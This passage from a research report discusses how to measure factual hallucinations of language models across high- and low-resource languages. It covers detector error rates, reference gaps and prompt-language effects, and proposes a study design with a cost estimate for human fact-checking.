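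Extra tokens also give a detector more chances to flag a correct answer by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% for a correct answer of 10 tokens and about 18% for one of 20 tokens.

Gaps in Wikipedia can also make true answers look false, as they did for GPT-4's Bengali biographies. mFAVA reduces this problem because its questions cover only facts in the reference text. But a true detail from elsewhere may still count as unverifiable, which is one of mFAVA's six categories of hallucination.

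Results can also depend on the language of the prompt. In Chataigner and colleagues' test, translated biographies from low-resource languages scored 47.6% when the prompt was in the same language and 56.9% when it was in English. The gap with English biographies fell from 24 points to 17. The models may have learned facts that they did not produce when prompted in the low-resource language. But the models also replied in the wrong language more often when the prompt was in English. The researchers discarded those replies, so the two averages cover different sets of biographies.

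### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would ask the same models the same questions in English and in several languages at each resource level, including some that GPT-4 wrote poorly, such as Amharic and Hausa. Native speakers of each language would write some of the questions, which would then be translated into all the other languages. Each language's set of questions would include famous and little-known subjects, both local and international.

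The models would answer under several conditions, and people would check a sample of the answers fact by fact. Each comparison in the table would test one possible explanation.

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Answers with and without a passage containing the facts | Whether models lack the knowledge or can't use it in that language |
| Questions in English and in the local language, with answers in the local language both times | Whether the wording of the request affects access to the facts |
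| Answers limited to five facts and answers of any length | How much answer length matters |
| Local and international subjects with similar amounts of published text | Whether the subject matters more than the language |
| Human verdicts based on one Wikipedia page and on the whole web | How many true facts the page lacks |
| Human and detector verdicts on the same answers | How the detector's errors vary by language |

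Researchers should report the share of claims that are false, the number that are correct, and how often models declined to answer or used the wrong language.

If a detector scored the remaining answers, its recall and false-alarm rate would have to be measured on real answers in each language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of human labels to correct results for several groups can bias the comparison, especially when the detector is weak. For the same reason, each model would need some checked answers of its own.

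Human checking wouldn't have to be very expensive. Researchers would need to check about 700 independent facts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-fact rates of 10% and 15%. At two minutes per fact and $20 an hour, that would cost about $470 per language for one model under one condition. The real cost would be higher, because facts from the same answer aren't independent and some would need a second opinion. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 10% versus 12%, would require more than 3,800 facts per language.
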